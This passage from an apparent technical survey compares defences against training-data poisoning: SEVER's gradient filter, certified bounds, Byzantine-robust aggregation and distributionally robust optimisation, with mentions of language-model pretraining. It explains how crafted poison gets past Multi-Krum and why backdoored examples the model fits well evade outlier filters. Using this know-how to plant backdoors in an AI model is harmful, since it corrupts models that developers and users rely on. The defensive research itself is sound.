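In *Sever*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018) run the filter only after training has finished, because running it at every step takes a lot of computation and they found that few of the rounds removed anything. Their method, SEVER, computes every example's gradient at the fitted parameters, finds the direction in which the gradients vary most, and removes the examples whose gradients are most extreme in that direction. It then retrains on the rest and repeats the process.

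The end of training is a good time to run the filter, because the gradients of all the examples then average to roughly zero. If poison has moved the model away from the right answer, the clean gradients still pull it back, so the poisoned gradients must cancel that pull. When 1% of the data is poisoned, the average poisoned gradient must be 99 times as long as the average clean one and point the opposite way, which is the pattern the filter detects.

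SEVER's guarantee requires the clean gradients to have variance at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction, whatever the parameters. With probability at least 9/10, SEVER then finds parameters at which the gradient of the clean risk has length at most of order $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, plus any error left by the underlying training method. This bound, too, does not depend on the dimension. For a convex loss, where every local minimum is a global minimum, a small gradient implies that the clean risk is close to its minimum. A neural network's loss is not convex, so the gradient may also be small at a bad solution. The guarantee also covers only clean risk, which a backdoor may not affect.

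Diakonikolas and colleagues tested SEVER on two linear models. One was a spam filter trained on 4,137 emails from the Enron corpus, with 5,116 features. Without poison, it misclassified 3% of test emails. They then added poison equal to 1% of the clean data and tried many versions of a strong published attack. SEVER's worst error was 7.3%, while the worst errors for six simpler defences ranged from 13.4% to 20.5%. The other model predicted how strongly candidate drugs act on a protein. Its mean squared error was 1.23 on clean data. With 10% poison, the error was 1.42 under SEVER and between 1.51 and 2.33 under the alternatives.

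Several of the simpler defences delete examples with a large loss or a large gradient. On the drug data, most of them did worse than no defence when the attack targeted them, because they mainly removed good data. Huber's loss, which limits the influence of badly fitted points, has a similar weakness, because coordinated outliers often fit the model they have corrupted better than the real data do.

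At 3% poison, SEVER's error on the spam data stayed below 7% for 42 of 48 attacks, but reached 13.5% in the worst of the other six. In those six, the model classified some of the poisoned emails correctly after the first round of training, so their gradients were zero and the filter could not detect them until it had removed other outliers. A third round of filtering brought the error on all six attacks down to 7.4% or less. The filter's failure to detect poison that the model fits well is a bad sign for detecting backdoored examples, since a model that has learned a backdoor also fits those examples well.

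### Certifying a filter against every attack

Tests like these can't rule out that an untried attack would succeed. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, looked for a bound that would hold for all attacks. In their setting, the attacker sees the clean data and adds poisoned points, numbering a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the clean ones. The defender deletes every point outside a permitted region $F$ and trains a linear classifier on the rest.

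Whatever poison survives must lie in $F$, so its loss can't exceed the loss of the worst point in $F$. For any parameters $\theta$, the total training loss is therefore at most

$$U(\theta) = (\text{average loss on clean data}) + \varepsilon \max_{z \in F}\, \ell(\theta; z).$$

The defender picks the parameters with the lowest training loss, so the smallest value of $U$ limits the damage from any attack. The algorithm finds this value by alternating between choosing the most harmful permitted point and adjusting the model to it. The chosen points form an actual attack. For a convex loss and a fixed region $F$, the damage from this attack nearly matches the bound, so the bound can't greatly overstate the damage an attack could do. The bound still depends on two approximations, that the model performs about as well on new data as on its training data and that deleting clean outliers doesn't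 change the model much. Minimising $U$ trains the model against a worst case, which is the idea behind DRO.

Steinhardt and colleagues first studied an idealised defence that is given the true centre of each class and deletes points too far from it. For telling handwritten 1s from 7s, the certified error was at most 7% even with poison equal to 30% of the clean data, and no attack they ran raised the error above 4%. For photos of dogs and fish, the certified bound was 10%. Film reviews from IMDB were much harder to protect. Poison equal to 3% of the clean data raised the error from 12% to 23%, even though the defence had the true centres. The reviews had 89,527 word features, most of them irrelevant to whether a review was positive, which gave an attacker many ways to create poison that the defence would not delete.

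A real defender has to estimate the centres from poisoned data. When Steinhardt and colleagues did this, the handwritten-digit classifier was still safe with 5% poison, but at 30% an attack shifted the estimated centres enough that the poisoned points passed the filter, and the error rose to 40%. The detector needs a robust estimate before it can work, which is the problem Loh described for deleting outliers in one dimension.

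These certificates are useful for comparing defences in advance. They can't guarantee a deployed model's robustness, because computing them requires the clean data, and they don't apply to neural networks, because the proof holds only for convex losses. A later section covers attacks designed to evade outlier removal.

### Byzantine-robust aggregation

Another line of work comes from distributed computing, where several machines, or workers, train a model together. Each worker computes a gradient on its own data and sends it to a server, which averages the gradients. A worker is "Byzantine" if it may send anything, because of a fault or an attack. Byzantine-robust methods replace the average with a statistic that is harder to corrupt. One choice is the coordinatewise trimmed mean, which drops the $f$ largest and $f$ smallest values of each coordinate and averages the rest.

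Data poisoning looks like a weaker threat, since a worker with poisoned data still computes its gradients honestly. One might therefore expect Byzantine defences to be excessive against it. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2026), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, prove that they are not, at least for a certain class of losses. Suppose $f$ of the $n$ workers have entirely poisoned data, with $f$ below $n/2$, and a number $b$ of the $m$ examples held by every other worker are also poisoned. Then no algorithm can guarantee an excess loss below the order of

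$$\frac{f\,\zeta^2}{n\,\mu} + \frac{b\,\sigma^2}{m\,\mu},$$

and trimmed means achieve this rate even if the $f$ workers are Byzantine. Here $\zeta^2$ measures how much the honest workers' average gradients differ from each other, and $\sigma^2$ how much gradients vary between examples on the same worker. The constant $\mu$ is large when the loss rises steeply away from its minimum.

A small example shows why the lower bound holds. Suppose that 100 numbers are 0, ten are 100, and ten of the 110 are poison. If the poison is the ten 100s, the clean mean is 0. If the poison is ten of the zeros, the 100s are genuine and the clean mean is 10. The data are identical in both cases, so any algorithm's estimate is wrong by at least 5 in one of them.

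When the workers' data differ a lot, $\zeta^2$ is large, and the same amount of poisoned data does more harm if it fills a few workers' datasets than if it is spread over all of them. By analogy, when a developer buys fine-tuning data from several contractors, bad examples may do more harm if they all come from one corrupt contractor than if the same number are scattered among all the contractors.

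A lab that pretrains on its own machines corresponds to a single worker, so only the second term, $b\sigma^2/(m\mu)$, applies. Taking a trimmed mean across the lab's machines would not achieve it. If 0.1% of examples are poisoned and each machine averages the gradients of 1,000 shuffled examples, about 63% of those averages include at least one poisoned example, and no such method can tolerate more than half. The trimming has to act on the gradients of individual examples, each of which has one entry per model parameter.

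Dimension can also enter the bound through $\sigma^2$. In SEVER's guarantee, $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance in any single direction, whereas Farhadkhani and colleagues use the total over all directions. If gradients vary equally in $d$ directions, the total is $d$ times as large, as they acknowledge. Their rate is optimal only when nothing but the total is known. The lower bound is proved with an example in which gradients vary along one line, so the two measures are equal. When gradients vary in many directions, a filter like SEVER's can have a much stronger guarantee.

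Farhadkhani and colleagues also assume that the gradient can be small only where the loss is close to its minimum, which excludes poor solutions where training might get stuck. They believe that the conclusion extends beyond this class of losses but have not proved it. They consider only attacks meant to raise the overall loss and leave targeted attacks as an open question.

### Turning malicious gradients into poisoned images

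Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, tested data poisoning on neural networks, where these proofs don't apply. Attackers who could send arbitrary gradients had already reduced networks to random guessing, but nobody had done this with a small share of poisoned data. Bouaziz and colleagues searched for ordinary-format images that would produce gradients close to known malicious ones. They trained small image classifiers on CIFAR10, a standard set of photos in ten classes, so random guessing is right 10% of the time.

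With plain averaging and basic gradient descent, 1% poison made three of four training runs collapse. Multi-Krum, a Byzantine-robust rule that averages only the gradients closest to their neighbours, was set to tolerate 10% bad gradients, but an attack with 5% poison still got past it and drastically reduced accuracy. Multi-Krum accepted 91% of those poisoned examples, but almost none from two cruder attacks. The successful attack is designed to produce a gradient that differs only modestly from the clean average in each coordinate. It relies on these differences adding up over many coordinates, much as the errors of the coordinatewise median do.

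These results support Farhadkhani and colleagues' view that defending against arbitrary gradients is not excessive when the real threat is bad data. They also indicate that a robust aggregation rule may fail on a neural network at contamination levels it should tolerate. But SEVER's filter, which Bouaziz and colleagues did not test, might have done better because it searches for a shared direction of excess variance in the gradients, whereas Multi-Krum compares distances between them.

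Poisoned data did not always do as much damage as malicious gradients. With Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step, malicious gradients at 1% still reduced accuracy to 10%. Poisoned images at 1% only lowered accuracy from 67.1% to 66.3% at its best, and the model took six passes through the data to reach that peak instead of four. Developers commonly use Adam or a variant to train transformers, the type of network behind language models.

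The attacker in these experiments also saw the model's current parameters at every training step and inserted new poison designed for them. Bouaziz and colleagues call this impractical for now. Someone who plants comments on web pages must write them months before training starts, without knowing any of the parameters.

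## The case for training against a worst-case perturbation set

Outlier-resistant estimators try to recover the answer that clean data would have given. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) instead looks for a model that would do tolerably well on every distribution close to the observed one, in the hope that the clean distribution is one of them. It does not try to identify the bad examples.

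Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the approach to 1958, when Herbert Scarf studied how much stock a seller should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. The best order is the one that does best under the worst demand distribution with that mean and variance. To apply the idea to training, write $\hat P$ for the observed data, with weight $1/n$ on each example, and $D$ for a measure of distance between distributions. DRO solves

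$$\min_\theta \;\; \max_{Q \,:\, D(Q, \hat P) \le \delta} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q}\,[\ell(\theta; z)].$$

The perturbation set is the ball of distributions within radius $\delta$ of the data. The inner maximum is the model's expected loss on the worst distribution in this ball, and the outer minimum is taken over the model's parameters to make this loss as low as possible. At $\delta = 0$ the ball contains only the data, so the formula reduces to ordinary training.

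Very different distributions can share a mean and a variance, so sets like Scarf's include many implausible distributions. A ball around the data avoids this, but which distributions it contains depends heavily on $D$.

### Balls that reweight the data

One family of distances, the divergences, compares the weights that two distributions give to the same examples. If $Q$ gives example $i$ the weight $q_i$, then

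$$D_\phi(Q, \hat P) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \phi(n q_i),$$

where $\phi$ is a convex function that equals zero at 1. A simple choice is $\phi(t) = (t-1)^2$. Suppose a model has a loss of 1 on nine examples and 11 on a tenth, so the average loss is 2 and the standard deviation is 3. In a ball of radius 0.01, the worst distribution gives the tenth example 30% more weight and each of the others 3.3% less. The expected loss rises to 2.3, which is the average plus 0.1 standard deviations.

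For this $\phi$ and a small radius, the worst case is the average loss plus $\sqrt{\delta}$ standard deviations. Blanchet and colleagues give a similar formula for other smooth divergences. Training against a divergence ball therefore penalises uneven losses. Some researchers have proposed using it to protect minority groups, whose losses have little effect on the average.

Every distribution in such a ball is a reweighting of examples already in the dataset, which is enough if the attacker has only added documents. Deleting the poison means giving it zero weight and multiplying the weight of each clean example by $1/(1-\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the contamination share. This reweighting has divergence $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$. With 0.1% poison, a ball of radius just over 0.001 contains the distribution of clean examples, so their average loss can exceed the whole dataset's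 average by at most about 0.032 standard deviations.

Reweighting cannot recover documents that the attacker has replaced. The inner maximum also puts extra weight on whatever the model fits badly, so it can magnify the effect of poisoned documents, a problem discussed in the next section.

### Balls that move the data

A Wasserstein ball allows the examples themselves to change, as long as they move an average distance of at most $\delta$, so it includes distributions over examples that nobody has observed.

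There are infinitely many such distributions, but a short argument lets us replace the search through them with a penalty. Let $L(\theta)$ be the fastest rate at which the loss can change as an example changes, with the parameters $\theta$ held fixed. The gradients that SEVER filters are instead taken with respect to the parameters.

1. If $Q$ is in the ball, some plan turns the data into $Q$ by moving examples an average distance of at most $\delta$.
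2. Moving one example a distance $d$ raises its loss by at most $L(\theta)\,d$.
3. Averaging over the whole plan, the loss rises by at most $L(\theta)\,\delta$.

This gives

$$\max_{Q \,:\, W(Q, \hat P) \le \delta} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta; z)] \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(\theta; z_i) \;+\; \delta\, L(\theta).$$

The extra term penalises a loss that is sensitive to its input. Suppose one model has an average loss of 0.50 with $L = 3$, and another has an average loss of 0.55 with $L = 1$. Ordinary training favours the first, but at radius 0.1 the bounds are 0.80 and 0.65, so the penalised version favours the second.

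For several common linear models the bound is exact. Suppose a model predicts $wx$ with $w = 3$, the loss is the absolute error, and only the input $x$ can move. Pushing $x$ a distance $d$ in the wrong direction raises the loss by $3d$, so the worst-case loss is the average plus $3\delta$. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, list the same equality for Huber's loss and for two classification losses, the hinge and logistic losses. With many inputs, the penalty is $\delta$ times the size of the weight vector, and the right measure of size depends on how $d$ is defined. If $d$ is the largest change to any single input, for example, the size is the sum of the absolute weights. Statisticians used penalties like these against overfitting before anyone derived them from DRO.

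The loss can't grow faster than linearly. With squared loss, an adversary could move a fraction $m$ of the data by a distance $\delta/m$. This uses exactly the permitted budget but adds on the order of $\delta^2/m$ to the expected loss, which grows without bound as $m$ shrinks, so the worst case is infinite, as Li and colleagues point out. Huber's loss avoids this because it grows only linearly beyond its threshold, which is also why it resists outliers.

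For a neural network, $L(\theta)$ is hard to compute, and it reflects only the single most sensitive point. Blanchet and colleagues describe an approximation for small moves, in which the loss changes by roughly its gradient with respect to the input times the move. The worst move is therefore in the direction of that gradient. If no example may move further than $\delta$, the penalty is about $\delta$ times the average length of the input gradient.

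### An upper bound on clean risk

The best argument that DRO protects against poison takes one line. If the clean distribution $P$ lies in the ball around the poisoned data, then for every $\theta$

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta; z)] \;\le\; \max_{Q \,:\, D(Q, \hat P) \le \delta} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta; z)],$$

because $P$ is one of the distributions over which the maximum runs. The left side is the clean risk, and DRO makes the right side as small as it can. In the example above, the second model's clean risk is at most 0.65 whatever the attacker did, provided that the radius is large enough.

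This bound has advantages over those in the previous section. It holds for any model, however it was trained, whereas SEVER's guarantee limits clean risk only if the loss is convex. Its right side depends only on the poisoned data, which the defender has, while the certificates that Steinhardt and colleagues computed need the clean data. Since DRO never has to identify the poison, attackers gain nothing by making it look ordinary.

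But a valid bound doesn't always lead to a better model. Suppose we estimate the middle of the numbers 1 to 9 by minimising the average absolute distance. The slope of that loss is 1 for every candidate estimate, so a Wasserstein ball adds exactly $\delta$ to the loss of each, and DRO returns the ordinary median. The median is a good choice here, but minimising the loss without the ball would also have given it. DRO changes the answer only when some models are more sensitive to their inputs than others.

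The bound can also be too loose to be useful. If $\delta$ is very large, the penalty dominates and the best linear model gives the same output for every input.

### How large the radius must be

Farokhi (2020), in *Regularization Helps with Mitigating Poisoning Attacks*, used this argument for data poisoning. The data come from Huber's mixture model, with $H$ as the distribution of the poison. Farokhi shows that, with high probability,

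$$W(\hat P, P) \;\le\; (\text{sampling error}) + \varepsilon\, W(H, P).$$

A ball with this radius contains the clean distribution, so the upper bound applies. The second term is the contamination share multiplied by how far the poison lies from the clean data.

A few poisoned examples far from the clean data can therefore require the same radius as many that are close to it. Moving every example by 0.1 gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.1, and so does moving 1% of examples by 10. The table compares three ways of changing a dataset. In each, all moves are in the same direction and no example lands where another used to be.

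| Change to the data | Total variation distance | Wasserstein distance | Furthest move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every example by 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1% of examples by 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.1% of examples by 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 | 1,000 |

A Wasserstein ball of radius 0.1 covers the first two changes. No method based on the contamination share can give a guarantee against the first, because the attacker has altered every example. The third change needs ten times the radius, although it alters only a tenth as many examples as the second.

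A Wasserstein ball therefore suits small edits well but wholly new documents poorly. Someone who writes a new document chooses how far it lies from the clean data, so no fixed radius is safe unless the distance between any two documents is limited. If that limit is $B$, poisoning a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data adds at most $\varepsilon B$ to the radius. But a ball large enough to cover moving 0.1% of the data by 1,000 also covers moving every example by 1, so the model must give up accuracy to guard against changes nobody made. SEVER's guarantee avoids this problem because its error depends on how many examples are bad, not on how far away they are.

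Poison adds less to the radius when it is very rare. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used would be 0.00025% of a corpus of 100 million. Even at a distance of 1,000 from the clean data, they would add only 0.0025 to the radius. A defender could probably accept that increase, but it would protect only clean risk. These figures also assume a sensible measure of distance between documents, which is difficult to choose for text, as a later section explains.

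Farokhi tested the penalty on three small public datasets: 1,599 wines with quality scores, 506 Boston neighbourhoods with house prices, and 48,842 census records with incomes. Farokhi trained the models on half of each dataset and tested them on the other half. The poison was crude, either random numbers in place of the inputs or wrong labels. On the wine data, the penalised models did significantly better than the ordinary one when there was a lot of poison, but worse when there was none. The penalty also helped on the other two datasets.

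These results are encouraging but only weak evidence about a determined attacker, since Farokhi did not design any of the attacks to get around the penalty. Farokhi also tried several penalty strengths instead of calculating the radius. A defender can't calculate it without knowing where the poison came from. The sampling error in the bound is another obstacle, because it shrinks like $n^{-1/p}$, where $n$ is the number of records and $p$ is the number of values in each. A wine record has 12 values, so halving the sampling error takes 4,096 times as much data.

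### When every training image is slightly wrong

The most impressive results for this approach come from image classifiers. In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) studied an attacker who wants the trained model to fail on ordinary test images. The attacker may change every training image, but so little that a person would see almost no difference, and leaves all the labels correct.

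Their perturbation set limits the furthest move and not the average one. If no image moves by more than $r$, then every clean image lies within $r$ of its altered version. The clean image's loss can't exceed the highest loss within $r$ of the altered one, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell(\theta; x, y)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\Big[\max_{\lVert x' - x\rVert \le r} \ell(\theta; x', y)\Big].$$

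Here $P$ is the clean distribution, $\hat P$ the altered one, $x$ an image and $y$ its label. Adversarial training minimises the right side. For each image, it searches for a nearby version with a high loss, usually by taking a few steps along the input gradient, then updates the parameters on that version. Researchers had developed the method for a different threat, in which people tamper with inputs after training.

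Tao and colleagues tried six attacks on CIFAR10 that could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The table gives the resulting accuracy on clean test images.

| Training method | No attack | Most harmful attack | Least harmful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.6% | 9.4% | 61.4% |
| Standard, with random noise added | 94.3% | 10.5% | 63.4% |
| Adversarial | 85.2% | 82.8% | 86.7% |

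The worst attack left the standard model no better than random guessing, while the adversarially trained model lost at most 2.4 percentage points of accuracy. Random noise hardly helped, which indicates that searching for the worst nearby image matters. Adversarial training lowered accuracy by about nine points when there was no attack.

An outlier filter would be useless here. If every image is altered, the filter has no clean majority to rely on, and Tao and colleagues point out that deleting all the altered images would leave nothing to train on. Adversarial training coped with 100% contamination, but only because each alteration was small.

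The defender also has to choose $r$ without knowing what the attacker did. In further tests, a value that was too small gave little protection, while one that was too large reduced accuracy slightly. The shape of the set can matter more than its size. Tao and colleagues took a dataset in which each image is a handwritten digit stacked on a photo, and either half reveals the class. Models from standard training used only the digit, so their accuracy fell to about 49%, no better than guessing, when the digits were random. An earlier attempt at adversarial training allowed moderate changes to the whole image and did no better. When Tao and colleagues instead let the digit change completely and kept the photo fixed, accuracy with random digits rose to between 89% and 91%. They could choose that set because they knew which half was misleading, which a defender facing an unknown attacker would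 not know.

In a follow-up paper, *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) found that small changes to the training data can make an adversarially trained model vulnerable to small changes in its inputs after training, even if it still does well on unaltered images. The remedy is to train with a radius of $2r$. An input that someone has moved by $r$ after training is within $r$ of a clean image, which is within $r$ of its altered training version, so $2r$ covers both changes. They suggest that 1.5 to 1.75 times $r$ works better in practice.

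*What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) reports that another adaptation of adversarial training defended image classifiers against various poisoning attacks, and presents it as a general strategy against data tampering.

### Allowing for replaced examples

A perturbation set can also allow some examples to change completely. Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys (2023) built such a set in *Certified Robust Neural Networks*. The adversary may replace a fraction $\alpha$ of the data with anything, move every example a little, and then reweight the result within a divergence ball, which allows for sampling error. They prove that the worst-case loss over this set is an upper bound on the test loss if less than a fraction $\alpha$ of the training data is poisoned and any tampering after training stays within the small moves the set permits. The probability that the bound fails shrinks exponentially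 with the sample size.

This form of the upper-bound argument applies to neural networks. The guarantee doesn't depend on the number of parameters, which is a large advantage for big models, but it does depend on the size of the space of possible examples, which is enormous for text.

The bound also requires knowing the highest loss any possible example could have. Bennouna and colleagues use the highest loss in the current batch instead, so the quantity they minimise only approximates the certified one. In their experiments, the training loss was still an upper bound on the test loss with high probability.

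They trained on a quarter of CIFAR10 with 10% of the labels changed at random. The error on clean test images was 28.8% with ordinary training and 25.3% with their method. A divergence ball alone gave 28.4%, while a set that allowed only replacement matched the full method at 25.3%. Nearly all of the benefit therefore came from allowing for replaced examples. The replacement term may help because it heavily penalises confidently wrong answers, which discourages the network from memorising wrong labels.

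A rival defence, which trains separate models on disjoint parts of the data and combines their predictions by vote, had an error of 35.4%. The comparison is a little unfair to it, because it gives up accuracy to certify individual predictions. Random label changes are also much milder than a planned attack.

The extra computation could be a serious obstacle. On CIFAR10, a pass through the data took 0.24 minutes with ordinary training, 2.60 with adversarial training and 2.75 with the full method. Most of that time goes to searching for nearby images with a high loss, which a defence against replaced examples alone could skip. But protecting against small edits as well would multiply training time by about eleven, which is hard to imagine for a frontier pretraining run.

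*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) also limits both the number of altered examples and the size of each alteration. Its certificates come from training on random subsets of the data with noise added, not from minimising a worst-case loss.

### DRO in language-model training

Developers of language models have used DRO, but mostly for other purposes. Li and colleagues list applications in pretraining, fine-tuning, pruning (removing parameters to make a model smaller) and alignment. In the clearest pretraining example, *DoReMi*, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) tested a method for deciding how much of each kind of text to include. They used the Pile, a public corpus whose 22 domains include Wikipedia, computer code and web pages.

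DoReMi starts by training a small reference model in the usual way. It then trains a second small model, called the proxy, to solve

$$\min_\theta \max_{\alpha} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i \,\big(\text{proxy's loss on domain } i - \text{reference model's loss on domain } i\big),$$

where the weights $\alpha_i$ are non-negative and sum to 1. The perturbation set thus contains every possible mixture of the $k$ domains. Subtracting the reference model's loss keeps the maximum from settling on text that is hard for any model to predict. During training, the weights rise on domains where the proxy is furthest behind. Xie and colleagues then average the weights over the whole run, discard the proxy, and train a much larger model on the resulting mixture.

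The new mixture, chosen using proxies of 280 million parameters, raised the average accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model by 6.5 percentage points on five question-answering and text-completion tasks. The model needed 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000 to reach the accuracy obtained with the standard mixture. Training the two small models took 8% of the computation needed for the large one. These results indicate that at least one form of DRO is practical in pretraining.

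None of this was meant as a defence against poisoning. DoReMi weights whole domains, so a few hundred poisoned documents in a large domain would barely affect that domain's average loss or weight. The large model is then trained to minimise average loss on the chosen mixture, rather than a worst-case loss.

The new mixture may even have increased the exposure to poison. It raised the share of one collection of web pages from 11% to 61% and cut a collection of biomedical papers from 11% to 0.5%. If 0.1% of those web pages were poisoned, the poisoned share of the whole training set would rise from 0.011% to 0.061%. A larger proxy favoured a different web collection, so the effect could vary between runs. But an objective designed for efficiency does not account for whether strangers can edit the text.

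## Does the attacker act before or after training?

DRO over a divergence ball gives extra weight to a poisoned document with high loss, while a robust estimator reduces its weight or removes it. Blanchet and colleagues attribute this difference to timing, since they see DRO as protection against changes that happen after the developer has chosen a model and robust statistics as a way to repair damage that happened before.

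### Two games with a different order of play

Let $P$ be the clean distribution and $\hat P$ the data that the developer has. In the DRO game the developer chooses the parameters $\theta$, and an adversary then picks the distribution on which people will use the model:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{B}(\hat P)} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q}[\ell(\theta; z)].$$

Here $\mathcal{B}(\hat P)$ is the perturbation set. Blanchet and colleagues assume that the training data are clean and that conditions may change later, as when a hospital trains a model on patients from one city and uses it in another. The developer can't respond to the change, so it makes sense to plan for the worst case.

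In the robust statistics game the adversary goes first and replaces $P$ with a contaminated distribution $\tilde P$ from some set $\mathcal{A}(P)$. The developer receives data from $\tilde P$ and applies a rule $\hat\theta$ that turns a dataset into parameters. People then use the model on the clean distribution:

$$\max_{\tilde P \in \mathcal{A}(P)} \; \min_{\hat\theta(\cdot)} \; \mathbb{E}_{\hat P \sim \tilde P}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}\big[\ell(\hat\theta(\hat P); z)\big]\Big].$$

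Moving second is an advantage. Suppose model A has a loss of 1 on distribution X and 5 on distribution Y, model B has a loss of 5 on X and 1 on Y, and model C has a loss of 3 on both. A developer who must choose a model before the adversary chooses a distribution does best with C, which has a loss of 3, but one who sees the adversary's choice first can get a loss of 1.

Real poisoning gives the developer less of an advantage than this, because the poisoned data don't reveal what the attacker changed. The attacker may also know which training algorithm the developer will use. In that case the developer has in effect moved first, by choosing the rule $\hat\theta$, and should pick the rule with the smallest worst-case error. Most theorems in robust statistics are about this situation. The breakdown point, for example, describes the worst case for a fixed estimator. Robust statisticians are therefore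 just as pessimistic about the attacker, and become optimistic only once they have the data and must decide which of it to believe.

### Optimistic reweighting

A developer who knows that the data are contaminated can look for a plausible way to clean them up. Blanchet and colleagues write this as

$$\min_\theta \; \min_{Q \in \mathcal{R}(\hat P)} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q}[\ell(\theta; z)],$$

where $\mathcal{R}(\hat P)$ contains distributions that the data might have had before the contamination. The inner minimum picks the one that the model fits best. Formally, the only change from DRO is that a maximum has become a minimum, but the resulting estimators are very different.

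Blanchet and colleagues give an example by Jiang and Xie in which optimistic reweighting yields the median. To estimate the centre of $n$ numbers, solve

$$\min_\theta \; \min_{w} \; \sum_{i=1}^n w_i(\theta - x_i)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^n \frac{1}{w_i} = n^2,$$

with positive weights $w_i$. Equal weights of $1/n$ satisfy the constraint. For a fixed $\theta$, the best weights are inversely proportional to the distances $|\theta - x_i|$, which leaves every point with the same pull on the estimate. Substituting them into the sum gives

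$$\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n |\theta - x_i|\Big)^2,$$

which is smallest at the median. The weights need not add up to one, so this is a slight extension of the min-min formula.

If the data are the numbers 1 to 8 and a planted 1,000, the optimistic estimate is 5, whereas the ordinary mean is about 115. At $\theta = 5$, the planted number is 995 away and the 4 is 1 away, so the planted number gets 1/995 of the weight of the 4. If an adversary instead chooses the weights to make the loss as large as possible, and the weights only have to add up to one, all the weight goes to whichever number is furthest from the estimate. The best estimate is then halfway between the extremes, at 500.5.

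Optimism needs limits too. If $\mathcal{R}$ allowed every reweighting, it could put all the weight on one example, which the model would then fit perfectly. Blanchet and colleagues cite a theorem that avoids this by admitting only distributions that are close to the data in total variation and meet the part of the stability condition that concerns the mean. With that restriction, and clean data whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, the min-min estimate of a mean has an error of order

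$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)} + \sqrt{d/n},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the contamination share and $d$ the number of dimensions. No estimator can do better by more than a constant factor.

Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024), in *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics*, object that the min-min formula is not a robust formulation, because it contains no worst case and so nothing in it implies protection against an attacker. The argument for it is indirect, since it rests on the formula reproducing estimators already known to be robust. This objection seems right for the general formula, although the theorem above provides a direct guarantee in one case. The min-min problem is also harder to solve, since it is usually non-convex even when the corresponding DRO problem is convex.

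### Ten poisoned examples in a thousand

Suppose a developer has 1,000 training examples, an attacker has poisoned ten of them, and the model fits those ten worse than any others. One common form of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises the average loss on the 5% of examples with the highest loss. Those 50 examples include all ten poisoned ones, so the poison's weight in the training objective rises from 1% to 20%. Trimming the 1% of examples with the highest loss removes all ten.

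Suppose the 990 clean examples are zeros, the ten poisoned ones are 100s, and the loss is squared error. Ordinary training returns the mean, which is 1. Trimming returns 0, the right answer. Training on the worst 5% minimises $0.2(100-\theta)^2 + 0.8\theta^2$ and returns 20.

A gentler divergence ball has the same problem. Under the squared divergence from the previous section, doubling an example's weight adds as much divergence as reducing it to zero. The smallest ball that contains the distribution of clean examples therefore also contains a distribution in which the poison has twice its original weight. If the poison has the highest loss and the clean losses are all similar, this distribution attains the inner maximum. The worst-case loss is still a valid upper bound on clean risk, but the model that minimises it has trained with the poison at double its original weight.

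Now suppose that the model fits the ten poisoned examples *better* than most clean ones. None of them is among the worst 50, so training on the worst 5% does not magnify them. But trimming doesn't help, because it removes ten clean examples that the model fits poorly, and the poison's share rises slightly, to 10/990 or 1.01%.

Backdoored examples have a low loss once the model has learned the backdoor, so neither trimming nor worst-case training reliably removes them. Training on the worst 5% would leave them out for a while, but if the model began to forget the backdoor, their loss would rise and they could return to that group. Early in training, before the model has learned the trigger, these examples probably have a high loss. Worst-case training might then teach the backdoor faster, while trimming would have its best chance of removing the examples.

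### DRO with trimming

*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) tested how much outliers harm DRO in practice. The paper used DRO for its more usual purpose, making a model work well for every group in a population when the training algorithm doesn't know who belongs to which group. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend, two versions of DRO were less accurate than ordinary training, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training.

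To test whether outliers were responsible, they trained an ordinary model, deleted the 200 examples with the highest loss, and repeated this four more times, removing 1,000 of the 5,049 training examples in total. DRO was stable and accurate on the remaining data. They then flipped 20% of the labels at random, which hardly affected ordinary training but made DRO much worse again. The training loss had fallen steadily during the original runs, so the optimiser was working as intended.

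Their remedy, DORO, trims before it takes the worst case. At each training step it sorts the examples in the batch by loss, sets aside a fraction $\varepsilon$ with the highest losses, and applies DRO to the rest. In the notation used above, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \min_{P'} \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{B}(P')} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q}[\ell(\theta; z)],$$

where $P'$ is what remains of the training distribution after removing a share $\varepsilon$. The objective is optimistic about which data are genuine and pessimistic about which group the model will serve.

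The table shows accuracy on the group that the model classifies least accurately, for the version of DRO that trains on the worst examples. CelebA contains photos of faces, and CivilComments contains online comments that the model must classify as toxic or not.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | DRO | DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
| CelebA | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% |
| CivilComments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% |

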